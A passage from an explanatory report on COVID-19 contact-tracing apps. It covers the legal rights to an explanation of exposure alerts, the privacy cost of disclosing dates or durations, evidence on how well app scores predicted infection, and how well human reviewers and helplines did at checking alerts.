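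Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act gives a separate right to an explanation to people who suffer a legal or similarly significant effect from a decision an organisation made about them using a high-risk AI system on the Act's list. The NHS score would almost certainly fall outside this right, because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. COVI's machine-learning model would count as AI, but contact tracing does not clearly belong to any of the listed fields, which include recruitment, credit, public benefits and the triage of emergency patients.

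Classifying a contact-tracing app as a medical device would not bring it under Article 86 either, since the article excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The Scottish Government thought its app was on the borderline of the lowest class of medical device. The EU has in any case postponed the rules for the listed systems to 2 December 2027. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the May 2026 agreement behind the postponement, and Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates its adoption to 29 June.

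In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new rules as more permissive, with safeguards instead of a general prohibition, and notes that they do not apply to earlier decisions. But Lewis Silkin's *UK data reform becomes reality* (2026) points out that the looser rules do not cover decisions that involve special category data, meaning sensitive information such as health records. The ICO opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March.

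If an exposure alert counts as a significant decision, it would therefore remain under the stricter rule. The amended UK GDPR, still titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), allows a solely automated decision based on health data in two situations. In the first, the decision is necessary for a contract or is required or authorised by law, and there is a substantial public interest. England's reliance on the NHS Act would fit this. In the second, the decision is based entirely on data to which "the data subject" has explicitly consented. Northern Ireland's approach fits this less easily, because Sam's alert depended on both Ruth's test result and his own phone's records, and each of them could consent only for themselves.

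Whatever the legal ground, the authority must now give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old Article 22 expressly gave these rights only for decisions based on contract or consent. Someone in Sam's position would no longer have to look in a different statute for the safeguards on an alert under the NHS Act.

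The new law leaves open whether an alert is a decision, but it lets a minister settle the question. The Secretary of State can make regulations specifying that a type of decision does or does not have a similarly significant effect, and can set out how and when authorities must provide the safeguards. A government preparing for another pandemic could declare that exposure alerts do not have such an effect, which would largely remove the duty to review them, or declare that they do and require an answer to every objection within a day. Parliament would have to approve the regulations in either case.

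## How much of the reason can be shown to the person alerted

A health authority can safely tell Sam how the system works, because the formula and the threshold contain no personal information. The facts behind his own alert are harder to disclose, because if he learns that he spent ten minutes on Monday beside an infected person, he may be able to work out who it was.

### Publishing the system

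Germany's Corona-Warn-App, which also ran on the Google/Apple system, shows how much an authority can publish. The developers published the complete source code so that independent experts could look for weaknesses, as Hagendorf (2021) explains in *FAQ Corona-Warn-App*, a guide from the sports federation of the state of Hesse. In April 2020 the European Data Protection Board had asked for the code of both the app and its server to be open, so that anyone concerned could audit it. The project also described its risk calculation on the code-sharing site GitHub. When the method changed in October 2020, the project kept the old description but marked it as out of date and linked to the current one. The same labelling would have helped NHS app users, who could find two incompatible accounts of the threshold.

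An authority can also publish its reasons for the settings. In *Funktionsweise und Nutzen der Corona-Warn-App in der Corona-Krise* (Bundesregierung, 2020), a reply to questions from the FDP party in parliament, the German government said that testers had tried out the Bluetooth measurements in situations such as trains, supermarket queues and parties, and had then chosen a sensitive setting to miss as few risky encounters as possible. The FDP had also asked what the tests showed about partition screens, but the government did not answer, so a cashier working behind one would have learned little from the reply.

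Experts can do more with this material than most users can. Braband and Schäbe (2021) concluded in *Risk Model of German Corona Warning App* that the app did not assess risk at all. They found that it relied on one quantity, a weighted exposure time, and grossly underestimated it, so the app might wrongly reassure people. For non-experts, Cohen (2020) describes in *Research Summary* a proposal for "FactSheets", a standard list of questions to ask before downloading a tracing app, including how accurate its measurements are and which risks, such as poor ventilation, it cannot detect.

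But users mostly want to know about their own contact. Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of User Experience in Automated Information Processing on Perceived Usefulness*, surveyed 317 users of the German app in summer 2022 and asked what information they would like from it. Of the 211 requests in their answers, 111 concerned the time of the contact, 45 the place, and 30 details such as distance and masks. Only 12 concerned how the app calculated risk in general. The participants volunteered through social media and were keener on technology than the average person, so the general public is unlikely to be more curious about the calculation.

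### What a date gives away

Leila works from home, and on Tuesday she saw only her piano teacher. If she gets an alert that gives Tuesday as the date of exposure, she knows that her teacher has tested positive.

Suppose instead that she met eight people on Tuesday, for 10, 12, 20, 22, 30, 45, 60 and 90 minutes, and forty people over the whole fortnight.

| What the alert tells Leila | People it could have been |
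|---|---|
| a contact in the last 14 days | 40 |
| a contact on Tuesday | 8 |
| Tuesday, for less than half an hour | 4 |
| Tuesday, for about 20 minutes | 2 |
| Tuesday, for about 45 minutes | 1 |

Anything else she knows narrows the list further, such as which of the eight do not have the app or which of them has a cough. She may also guess wrong. If the infected person was a stranger who sat near her on the bus that day, she may blame a friend, who would then have to produce a negative test to clear their name.

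An alert without a date reveals who was infected only in unusual cases. The Department of Health and Social Care admitted in *NHS COVID-19 app*, its privacy notice for the August 2020 trial, that a user who had been in contact with only one person could infer who was infected. It thought this unlikely ever to happen and pointed out that manual tracing carried the same risk. Including a date would make such cases much more common, because someone who meets dozens of people in a fortnight may well meet only one on a particular day.

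The same details would be harmless in Sam's case because Ruth is a stranger he will probably never see again, but a phone cannot distinguish strangers from friends. It also could not simply withhold the date on days with few contacts. The codes change, so a friend who stays for two hours leaves about eight of them, much like eight people passing through.

People may also be less willing to share a positive result if the alert could identify them, which would reduce the number of alerts. Between September and early November 2020, 42% of Corona-Warn-App users with a positive result chose not to share it, according to figures quoted by the FDP. In a German government telephone survey, users suggested that others might hold back because of data protection and social disadvantages. These were guesses about other people's motives, and nobody measured how showing dates would affect sharing. If it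 cut the share of users who passed on their result from 58% to 50%, about one alert in seven would not be sent.

### What European regulators would allow

Under PRIV-7 in the annex to the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, an app should tell users only whether they were exposed and, if possible without revealing information about others, how many times and on which dates. Under PRIV-8, nothing the app conveys may let users identify an infected person or that person's movements. PRIV-9 likewise bars information that would let health authorities identify exposed users.

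Sam could therefore learn that he had one exposure, on Monday, but not that it lasted ten minutes or that the phones were 1.5 metres apart. Leila should not even learn the date if it would identify her piano teacher. The Board does not explain how an app could determine this in advance. Under another item, PRIV-4, users should learn nothing about other users, including whether they carry the virus. Read literally, PRIV-4 would forbid alerting anyone who had met only one person. The annex makes more sense as a list of aims that designers have to balance.

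### When the authority has no record

The phone must limit what it shows Sam to protect Ruth's anonymity. An official is also limited in what they can tell him, because Sam is anonymous too. With the Google/Apple system, only Sam can supply the details of the encounter, so an official can't explain or check the alert without his help, even with more staff or better training.

Under the NHS privacy notice, the department would not collect extra information merely to identify someone who asked for their data, and could not act on most other data-rights requests either. Users could view the data held in the app, but the notice's list of personal data on the phone covers the postcode district, symptoms, scanned venue codes and the phone's own random codes, and does not include the length or closeness of any encounter.

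A central database would solve only the official's problem. An official at the health service could look up Sam's ten minutes on Monday, but would still have to decide whether to tell him. Leila could identify her teacher just as easily from a date read out over the telephone. The state would also hold a record of who had met whom. The European Data Protection Board considered both centralised and decentralised designs viable with adequate security, and asked developers to weigh their effects on privacy and people's rights. It added that decentralised designs generally fit better with data minimisation, the principle of collecting no more data than necessary.

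Germany kept the decentralised design and left the assessment of individual cases to an interview. The federal government told parliament that only a personal conversation with the local health office or a family doctor could establish whether a warned user met the criteria for a "category I" contact, on which the authorities could base further measures such as quarantine. The doctor then depends on what the patient remembers. If the phone shows the date of the encounter, they can discuss who the patient met that day and whether the windows were open, but without a date they have to go through the past two weeks.

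### What the apps showed

The British alert was the least informative, giving no date, duration or distance in October 2020. Germany ruled out the other extreme, a warning at the moment of contact, which Hagendorf explains would reveal the infected person's identity. The German app's alerts fell between these extremes, and their precision changed over time.

At first the app mainly displayed a risk status, which was low, increased, or unknown if the app had not been running long enough. According to an English glossary from the Bundesregierung (2020), the status came from an aggregated score for all of the user's exposures, so "increased risk" did not show whether the user had had one long encounter or several shorter ones. The status was also easy to misread. The German news service tuenews describes two women on a train who feel safe without masks because their app reports a low risk. Low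 risk meant only that the app had recorded no recent contact with anyone known to be infected, and the person opposite them might not have had a test yet.

*Corona-Warn-App* (2020) reports that in November 2020 the app's developers were considering an optional contact diary. Users would write down encounters, such as long stays in closed rooms, to help them remember if they later tested positive. The railway workers' union EVG (2021) told its members that by April 2021 the diary also contained an encounter history, which showed the days of risky encounters. Entries remained for up to 14 days.

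The history gave German users about as much as PRIV-7 allows. Putting the dates in a diary was clever, because the user's own notes supply what the phone cannot record. Someone who has written "dinner at Anna's, windows shut" under Tuesday can judge the exposure far better than from a date alone, but can also work out that Anna was probably the infected contact. The app disclosed no name, but it made this inference easier for the users who kept the most careful notes.

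### Giving part of the reason

The simplest compromise between showing only the date and showing the full record is to give the duration in broad bands. If Leila is told the contact lasted "less than half an hour", it could have been with any of four people, compared with two if she is told "about 20 minutes". This loses little useful information, because the NHS app's readings were too far apart to distinguish a 20-minute contact from a 22-minute one. A band also gives users a fairer idea of how precise the measurement is than a figure in minutes would.

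The app could instead name the factor that raised the score most. Compared with the manual tracing rule, Sam's ten minutes multiply the score by 0.67 (10 ÷ 15), his distance by 1.78 (0.444 ÷ 0.25) and Ruth's standard infectiousness by 1, which gives his score of 1.19. He was therefore alerted mainly because he sat close to someone, and the app could tell him so without revealing much about Ruth.

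Suppose a user spent five minutes at 1.5 metres from somebody highly infectious. The multipliers for duration, distance and infectiousness are 0.33, 1.78 and 2.5, so the main factor is the other person's infectiousness. Naming it would reveal roughly when that person's symptoms began, and a user whose friend fell ill at about that time could identify them. The app would have to name closeness instead, which is a true factor but not the main one. In Germany, naming the main factor would have been uninformative if Braband and Schäbe are right that the app relied on weighted exposure time alone, because every user would have got the same answer.

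Counterfactual explanations, which the EU's Court of Justice thought might suffice in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, reveal more than they seem to. Suppose Sam learns from the NHS app that he would have had no alert if he had sat more than 1.55 metres away. The formula and threshold are public, so he can calculate that the contact lasted ten minutes (1.55² × 3.75 × 1.11 = 10), assuming standard infectiousness. A full explanation of the system therefore makes each detail about a particular alert more revealing. To hide the duration, the app's designers would have to round its counterfactuals too.

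Schrills and colleagues suggest differential privacy, a family of methods that add random noise to data so that nobody can learn much about any one person from the result. It suits statistics better than a single alert. If the app randomly moved the date in Leila's alert by a day or two, she might count her isolation from the wrong day and think back to the wrong meetings.

They also found that many users wanted to tell the app things, such as whether they had worn a mask or been indoors. Giving this information reveals nothing about the index case. But Sam can say whether he wore a mask only if he knows which day the app is asking about, so it would still have to give him a date.

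*Realizing the Promise of Automated Exposure Notification (AEN) Technology* (2020) recommends that the notification should only ask the user to open the app, which would reveal the contact after they log in. This would keep a colleague who glances at Sam's phone from seeing the alert. It would not hide Ruth's identity from Sam, but it addresses part of the worry about employers that led COVI's designers to keep the risk level off the screen.

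### Do reasons change what people do?

If explanations made people more likely to isolate, a health authority would have a strong reason to accept some risk to index cases. But explanations might also help people talk themselves out of isolating, and there is some evidence for both effects.

For *Exploring the acceptability of digital contact tracing for UK students*, Murray-Rust, Soares and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 current or recent UK university students, half of them from China. The interviewees saw mock alerts ranging from a plain instruction to isolate, through a personal risk level, to a log of contacts with times and a map. The plain alert convinced few. One student wondered whether walking past someone in a shop would count as a contact. She said that without details she would assume the infected person had been at the other end of the shop, while specifics would make it "a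 lot more real". She still would not have isolated, but would have been more careful.

Others would have used the details to judge for themselves. One student would isolate for two weeks after touching a patient, but thought it "not a big deal" if an infected person had only stood nearby in a shop. Physical contact is a poor guide to the risk from an airborne virus, and opponents of disclosure fear this kind of reaction. Another student said he would start working out who had been sick, and would like the information but did not agree with it ethically. Some found the personal risk level persuasive, and others found it confusing. All of them were predicting their own behaviour from drawings of an app that did not exist.

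Evidence from people who received real alerts is scarce. *Using Venn Diagrams to Evaluate Digital Contact Tracing* reports a Swiss panel survey in which 29 participants had received one. Twenty-two took at least one of the recommended actions, including 17 who sought a test, and five ignored the alert. In one group of seven, five sought a test although they had not given contact with an infected person as a reason for quarantine. So some people will act on an alert even when they cannot connect it with anyone they know. But the sample is too small, and too dependent on self-reported behaviour, to show whether a fuller message would have persuaded the five who ignored theirs.

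*Individual feedback on risk for acquiring SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Takahashi, Nohara and Kawachi, 2026) is the largest study of personal risk information. It used surveys that Iwate, a prefecture of 1.2 million people in northern Japan, sent through the messaging app LINE between February 2021 and January 2022, in which participants reported what they had done in the past week. A tool called microCOVID estimated each person's infection risk by multiplying the risk of their activities, the number of people they had met and the risk those people posed. One microCOVID is a one-in-a-million chance of infection, and the study counted 25 or more as high risk. Participants could choose whether to receive their result, which arrived about a week later.

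The researchers compared each survey with the next, which gave them four samples of 9,385 to 11,907 people. They expected people who saw their risk to behave more cautiously afterwards. The results, expressed as odds ratios, were inconsistent. A ratio above 1 means the change was more common among people who had received feedback.

| Period | Change | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2021 | from low to high risk | 1.50 (1.06 to 2.12) |
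| July to October 2021 | from high to low risk | 1.29 (1.03 to 1.62) |
| October 2021 to January 2022 | from high to low risk | 0.50 (0.26 to 0.98) |

Feedback was associated with riskier behaviour in the first period, improvement in the third and less improvement in the last. The main analysis found no clear effect for April to July 2021.

The differences behind these ratios are small or involve few people. Before adjustment for age, sex or occupation, 4.1% of the people who began the first period at low risk and received feedback moved to high risk, against 3.2% of those who declined it. Between July and October, 512 of the 518 high-risk people who received feedback moved to low risk, as did 102 of the 105 who did not, so something other than feedback must have caused most of that change. Only 92 people began the last period at high risk, and 19 of them had declined feedback.

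The findings are hard to interpret because participants chose whether to ask for their result. Between 81% and 86% of each sample did, and they may have differed from the rest in ways the survey did not record. Between 37% and 50% of participants did not answer the next survey, and young men and service workers dropped out more often. The researchers also suggest that outside events, such as the start of vaccination and the easing of emergency measures in spring 2021, may have affected the findings.

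More importantly for Sam, the feedback concerned people's general habits, not a particular contact with an infected person. It arrived after a week and included no request to stay at home, whereas an exposure alert arrives within hours and contains one definite request. Takahashi and colleagues mention research on diet and exercise which suggests that feedback works better when it is continuously available and people can act on it. The study is good evidence against assuming that a personal risk figure makes people careful. It only weakly supports the fear of COVI's designers that such a figure would make some people reckless, and it does not test whether a date or a duration would help.

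Researchers have tested messages about tracing apps, but mostly to see whether people would install one. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reports a randomised trial in Louisiana of 14 Google adverts promoting the state's app. *Don't get it or don't spread it* describes another trial, in the newsletter of an American COVID-19 website. In *Information Safety Assurances Increase Intentions to Use COVID-19 Contact Tracing Applications*, 1,114 people rated how likely they were to download an app before and after reading a message, and the average rose from 3.96 to 4.60. *What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App?* (2020) comes closest to the problem of identification, because some participants read that exposed users could guess who had infected them, but it too measured the intention to install.

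In a survey by Schrills and colleagues, users who considered the German app trustworthy were much more likely to intend to keep using it. The largest part of that trust was whether the app's results helped them judge their situation. This fits the idea that reasons build trust, but people who already like an app may rate everything about it more highly, and intending to use an app is different from staying at home after an alert.

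Direct evidence is thin, and there appears to be no published trial that gave some alerted users a reason, gave others none, and compared what they did next. This is partly because the apps are anonymous. The German developers acknowledged in *Corona-Warn-App* that the app collected so little data that the Robert Koch Institute could assess its effectiveness only within narrow limits. They planned a link to a voluntary survey, but that would cover only the people willing to answer it.

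A trial would still have been possible without identifying anyone. Each phone could have decided at random whether to show the date of contact, then reported to the health service which version it had shown and whether its owner booked a test through the app. The NHS app already sent similar anonymous data after an alert. With millions of alerts, even a difference of one percentage point in test bookings would have been detectable within weeks, although the trial would not have measured how many people stayed at home.

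## Whether human reviewers judge exposure better than the score

Huq suspected that adding a human check to a decision tool can create more errors than it removes. The case for prior review depends on the opposite being true, at least for facts like the cashier's screen. In the cleanest test, tracers and a formula would judge the same contacts separately, and all those contacts would then be tested for the virus, but no published study appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from England and Wales, where epidemiologists compared the NHS app's scores with users' later test results, and from Australia, where researchers followed health staff who checked every contact an app had found before they rang anyone.

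### Higher scores and later infections

Ferretti and colleagues analysed 7 million alerts that the NHS app sent between April 2021 and February 2022, covering 23 million hours of contact. When a phone alerted its owner, it sent the health service a packet of data for each 30-minute window above the threshold, giving the date, duration and closeness of the contact, the phone's model and software version, and the owner's postcode district. If the owner reported a positive test within 14 days of the exposure, the phone sent the same packets again with a marker added, so the team could see which contacts had preceded a positive test. Because the app was anonymous, the team linked packets to one person by keeping only those from days when a single user with that combination of phone and district had received an alert. This left them with 60% of the packets.

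After the team subtracted the infections that users would probably have caught elsewhere, each extra point in a window's score added about 0.3 percentage points to the chance that the user caught the virus in that window and reported it. The relation was close to linear, so a window that scored 6 carried about five times the risk of Sam's, which scored 1.19, though both would have produced the same message.

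For Sam, the line gives 1.19 × 0.3%, or about 0.36%. But the team showed this relation for contacts of one to three hours, and their separate estimate for short contacts, 1.1% per hour, gives 0.18% for his ten minutes. Many infected people never reported a test, so the true figures are higher. Even if they are three times as high, Sam's chance of having caught the virus from Ruth was about 1% at most. The score could rank contacts well and still not settle whether someone near the bottom of the ranking should stay at home.

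### What 3.4% does and does not count

About 240,000 of the 7 million alerts (3.4%) preceded a reported positive test. This underestimates how many recipients were infected, because some never took a test, some did not enter the result in the app, and some entered it too late. Among all British adults, there were two to three times as many infections as recorded cases in that period. If alerted users were similar, between 7% and 10% of them had the virus.

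The other 90% or more may still have received correct alerts. Suppose 1,000 people each spend an hour near an index case. At 1.1% per hour, about 11 of them will catch the virus and report it. The other 989 were also exposed, so their alerts were correct. Conversely, someone whose phone detected a neighbour through a wall may catch the virus at work that week and be counted among the 240,000 despite having received a false alert. Nobody can work out the number of false alerts from these data, because the phones did not record whether there was a wall between two people.

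Alerts were also more informative at some stages of the epidemic than at others. Kendall and colleagues compared users who had recently received an alert with users who had not. In May 2021, when the virus was scarce, the odds of reporting a positive test were 77 times higher in the alerted group. The lowest figure that year was 2.4 times higher. The researchers attributed most of the fall to rising infections among users without a recent alert, though some alerted users may have deleted the app before they tested positive.

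### Does accuracy require a score that nobody can explain?

A defender of opaque scores can argue that an app has to choose between a simple formula it can explain and a complicated model that predicts better. Ferretti and colleagues tested this on the NHS data. They trained several machine-learning models, including ones that combine hundreds of small decision rules, on the scores, durations, date, region, day of the week and local infection rate, and compared them with much simpler predictors.

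The team measured each model by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen alerted user who later reported a positive test than to a randomly chosen alerted user who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model using only the duration of the contact and the background risk (how common infection was among app users in the area) reached 0.73, close to the best result of any model.

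So on these data, an unexplainable model would have been almost no more useful to the health service. The two-part version is easy to explain: the user spent about an hour near an infected person, in an area where many people have the virus. Even the app's own method, which used the highest-scoring window, was only slightly worse than total duration at distinguishing the two groups.

The result has limits. The team's main model estimated background risk from test results in the 14 days after each alert, whereas a live app would have had only the latest figures. Background risk also improves the prediction partly by capturing infections from other sources. An outbreak in Sam's town makes him more likely to test positive regardless of how near he sat to Ruth, and an honest explanation would separate the two. The data cover only people the app had alerted, so they cannot show how well any model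 would have handled the office worker who sat 3 metres from a colleague all day and never reached the threshold.

Every model worked from what the phones had recorded. An AUC of 0.73 means that a model comparing a positive case with a negative one ranks them in the wrong order about 27 times in 100. More elaborate mathematics did not improve this, but information about masks or ventilation might. COVI's designers wanted to collect some of that information, but their evidence came from simulations, so nobody knows how much accuracy it would have added.

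Machine learning can produce a transparent score. In *Risk score learning for COVID-19 contact tracing apps*, Murphy, Kumar and Serghiou (2021) kept the standard Google/Apple formula, which has the same three factors as the NHS score, and let an algorithm choose its ten numbers, such as the weights for signal strength and infectiousness. They compared this with the settings of the Swiss app, which many other health authorities had copied. Those settings counted a minute of strong signal in full and a minute of medium signal as half, and ignored the index case's infectiousness.

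The learned numbers predicted infection better than the Swiss ones in every test, often by a wide margin. But the researchers, who worked at Google, had no real data. They generated the exposures and infections with a simulator built on much the same assumptions as the formula, which favours the method. The learned numbers still did better when the researchers made the simulator less like the formula, although accuracy fell. It also fell when the simulated phones missed more contacts. A user could still check the result by hand, but the health authority would justify its weights with data, whereas the Swiss had relied on expert judgement.

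### Fewer alerts from a longer threshold

The NHS data also suggest that a better rule could have spared more people an alert than any reviewer would have. Among the contacts that led to an infection, half lasted six hours or more, and 82% lasted over an hour. Ferretti and colleagues concluded that a threshold of one hour would have kept more than 80% of the effectiveness of contact tracing. Because half of all contacts in the study lasted 40 minutes or less, this threshold would also have removed more than half of the 7 million alerts, including Sam's.

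The 80% figure is generous because it includes people who live with the index case. The team treated anyone recorded near an index case for at least eight hours in one day as a household contact. These people made up 6% of contacts but 41% of infections, and most of them would presumably have heard the news at home. Of every 100 infections, 82 followed contacts of more than an hour, and 41 of those were in households. The one-hour rule would therefore have caught 41 of the 59 infections outside the household, or about 70%. A health authority might still accept missing the other 30% or so in exchange for millions fewer alerts, but that is a larger loss than the headline figure suggests.

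An automated system can also send a milder alert. Ferretti and colleagues had earlier proposed "amber" notifications, which would ask contacts at intermediate risk to take a laboratory test while carrying on with their lives. Only the longest exposures would lead to quarantine. In the team's illustrative model, the best use of amber notifications either cut the social and economic cost of tracing by 30% to 50% with a similar effect on the epidemic, or increased the effect by 30% to 50% at a similar cost. These figures assume that people respond to the milder message as intended.

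Amber notifications would also weaken the demand for prior review, because a mistaken request to test uses up an hour of the cashier's time, whereas a mistaken request to isolate can cost her two weeks' wages. A user who got an amber message would know roughly where their score lay without seeing the number.

### Staff who checked before they called

Australia's centralised COVIDSafe app worked the way supporters of prior review recommend. When a user tested positive and agreed to share their data, staff could see the names or aliases and phone numbers of people whose phones had been nearby, with the dates and times of contact. A filter had already removed contacts that did not meet an approximation of the official definition of a close contact, which was 15 minutes face to face or two hours in the same enclosed space. Staff then compared the remaining contacts with the index case's interview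 and with venues' attendance lists. They rang only the people they judged to be close contacts and asked them to quarantine for 14 days.

*Effectiveness evaluation of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales* (Vogt, Haire and colleagues, 2022) evaluated the app's use between May and November 2020. Of 619 people with locally acquired infections, 137 used the app. It suggested 205 contacts, of which staff confirmed 79 (39%) and rejected 126. The preprint, *Effectiveness of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales, Australia* (2021), reports that the rejected contacts were commonly people in the next flat, office or restaurant, or people queuing in their own cars for a drive-through test.

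Without the check, those 126 people would each have faced 14 days of quarantine, or 1,764 days in total. This is the best evidence that a reviewer can correct an app, and the corrections concerned facts that a radio signal cannot convey. A longer threshold seems unlikely to remove these mistakes, because a neighbour's phone on the other side of a bedroom wall may be in range for eight hours a night. Judged by duration alone, that neighbour is among the riskiest contacts in the data, and would have counted as a member of the household in the NHS study.

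However, the 39% is based on the staff's own judgement against the official definition, and the researchers did not report whether any of the 126 later fell ill. The study therefore measures how often reviewers disagreed with the app, not how often they were wrong, although the examples make it likely that they were usually right. The figure also doesn't transfer to the NHS app, which used different software. Australian staff complained that COVIDSafe recorded far too few contacts on iPhones and too many on Android phones, and worked badly unless it was open.

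Detection quality varied widely between apps, although the studies used different measures. Vogt and colleagues estimated that COVIDSafe found 15% of the close contacts it could have found. In Norway, Elmokashfi and colleagues put the technical efficacy of the first national app at 80%. *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*, which covers tracing apps in the Western Pacific, describes a small test in a Singapore hospital where 18 doctors carried the country's app for ten days and it detected none of their relevant contacts. A reviewer who checks a list from a phone cannot help people the app left off it.

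### What the checking cost

Sorting the app's contacts could also be slow, according to the six health workers whom Vogt and colleagues interviewed. They said that it sometimes delayed calls to real close contacts and that the app never shortened the search. *The COVIDSafe app was designed to help contact tracers* (2022), a summary for general readers, adds that staff thought the checking could easily have overwhelmed them if case numbers had been higher. The researchers did not measure the extra hours, so the evidence on workload is what the six workers reported.

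The app found 17 close contacts whom interviews had missed, none of whom turned out to be infected. Manual tracing identified more than 25,300 close contacts over the same six months, so the app's 17 were equal to under 0.1% of that total. Staff examined about 12 suggestions for each new contact.

Poletto and Boëlle (2022), in *Learning from the initial deployment of digital contact tracing apps*, think the staff check probably removed the app's main advantages, speed and scale. They also point out that New South Wales was unusual. An app had little to add there because interviewers already found nearly everyone, identifying more than 40 close contacts per case without ever being overwhelmed. In the UK, an early study of the NHS app recorded fewer than two contacts per case from manual tracing.

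The British figures look much worse for human tracers. Even in the last week of routine tracing in England, in February 2022, staff reached only 68% of recent close contacts, according to Kendall and colleagues. That percentage excludes contacts whom tracers never heard about. Vogt and colleagues report that tracers missed the 17 contacts found only by COVIDSafe partly because index cases had forgotten or misremembered a meeting and venues had incomplete attendance lists.

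In New South Wales, human judgement was therefore good at ruling out contacts that had not really happened but unreliable at recalling those that had. Ferretti and colleagues suggest that tracers could also improve the interviews by asking how long people spent with each contact, which they can usually say, and ranking contacts by the answer. The standard rule treats 15 minutes and 15 hours alike.

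### People who oversee algorithms

Research on human oversight in other fields is mostly discouraging. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for people to supervise government algorithms. Green found that they relied on the untested assumption that people can do this.

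In the studies Green reviews, some people defer to the algorithm too much, while others overrule it and do worse. Police officers in London who worked with live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended releasing before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm to reviewers did not reliably help, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong recommendations more. However, Green mentions an evaluation in which staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors.

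Green argues that a government which does not trust an algorithm without human overrides should improve it or stop using it. If the algorithm leaves out something essential, the designers should add it. Green also wants agencies to produce evidence that their reviewers improve decisions before relying on them, and to submit that evidence for public approval. Otherwise, Green warns, having a human reviewer reassures everyone and shifts the blame for bad results from the agency's leaders to its front-line staff. A tracer who approved hundreds of alerts a day from a screen would provide that reassurance and take that blame.

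*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It compared results across different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23). The loss was clearest in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as reviewers of alerts do.

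The outcome depended on who was better to begin with. Where the AI was the stronger, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Where the person was the stronger, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). One set of experiments in the review shows the pattern well:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
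| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own opinion over the machine's, while people who are bad at it don't, and reject some of the machine's correct answers.

The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the studies, and by 26 October 2026 the agents had extracted results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each step.

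In the newer findings, combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two handled different parts of the work, which only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had tried. People also gained more from AI that explained its output, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. The researchers call both findings exploratory, since studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

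Neither analysis is about contact tracing, and the 2026 one excluded rule-based aids, so it would not have covered a formula like the NHS's. More importantly, in most of the 2024 decision experiments the person and the machine each made a complete decision about the same case, whereas a tracer who rings Ruth learns things the phone did not have. The experiments are therefore a good guide to what happens when an official forms a second opinion from Sam's distance and duration, but not when she asks whether there was a wall.

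### When a reviewer adds something

What a reviewer can contribute depends on what she knows that the formula does not.

| Reviewer | Extra knowledge | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Official who sees only the score and threshold | none | repeats the score, or overrides it on a hunch |
| Official who sees distance and duration and estimates the risk afresh | none | probably ranks contacts less well than the formula |
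| NHS 111 operator | the user's account, but no record of the contact | can spot a wall or screen if the user thinks of the right occasion |
| New South Wales tracer | the index case's account, venue lists, dates and times | can reject contacts that were not real |

The first two would satisfy a rule that a person must approve each alert, but would delay alerts without making them more accurate. The tracer in the last row is useful because she finds out where everyone was, while the phone measures how long the contact lasted and finds the strangers Ruth could not name.

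The order of a tracer's questions probably also matters. In experiments that Green describes, people gave more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasised, often without noticing. If the first thing she sees is a score of 15, she may hear Sam's story about the party wall as an excuse. If she asks where he was and only then looks at the score, his answer has a fairer chance of changing her mind.

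## What happened when people disputed an alert or the system went wrong

Even a reviewer who asks good questions can help only if people can reach her, she knows enough about the case, and she can change the outcome. The helplines behind the British apps fell short on all three to some degree. Israel, which ordered people into quarantine using phone tracking by its security service, gave its reviewers more information and more power, and officials counted the results.

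### The British helplines

In Northern Ireland, people who wanted to question an alert could ring a helpline from 8.30 am to 5.30 pm, Monday to Friday, except on bank holidays. Anyone alerted after the helpline closed on a Friday had to wait until at least Monday. According to the Northern Ireland Department of Health, staff would explain the alert and its purpose, but would not know who the contact was with, or where or when it happened. The call was meant to help people decide whether to isolate. Callers could contest the alert, but the department did not say that staff could withdraw it. It advised anyone still dissatisfied to see a GP, who would have had no record of the contact either.

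Users also could not correct the record itself. Data protection law normally gives people a right to rectification, which means having wrong data about them corrected. The department wrote that it could not comply with requests for rectification or access because it held no personal data. If the phone had recorded a neighbour through a wall, the user could delete the record but not amend it.

In England, NHS 111 was easier to reach because it answers calls day and night. The app's final privacy notice, *NHS COVID-19 app*, listed both 111 and 119, the coronavirus helpline, as numbers users could ring to discuss their circumstances or what an alert meant for them. Operators could tell callers that they did not need to isolate, for instance if they had not been near anybody for a long time, which was the official example. But operators had no new information beyond the caller's own account,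 and no obvious way to cancel the countdown on the caller's screen.

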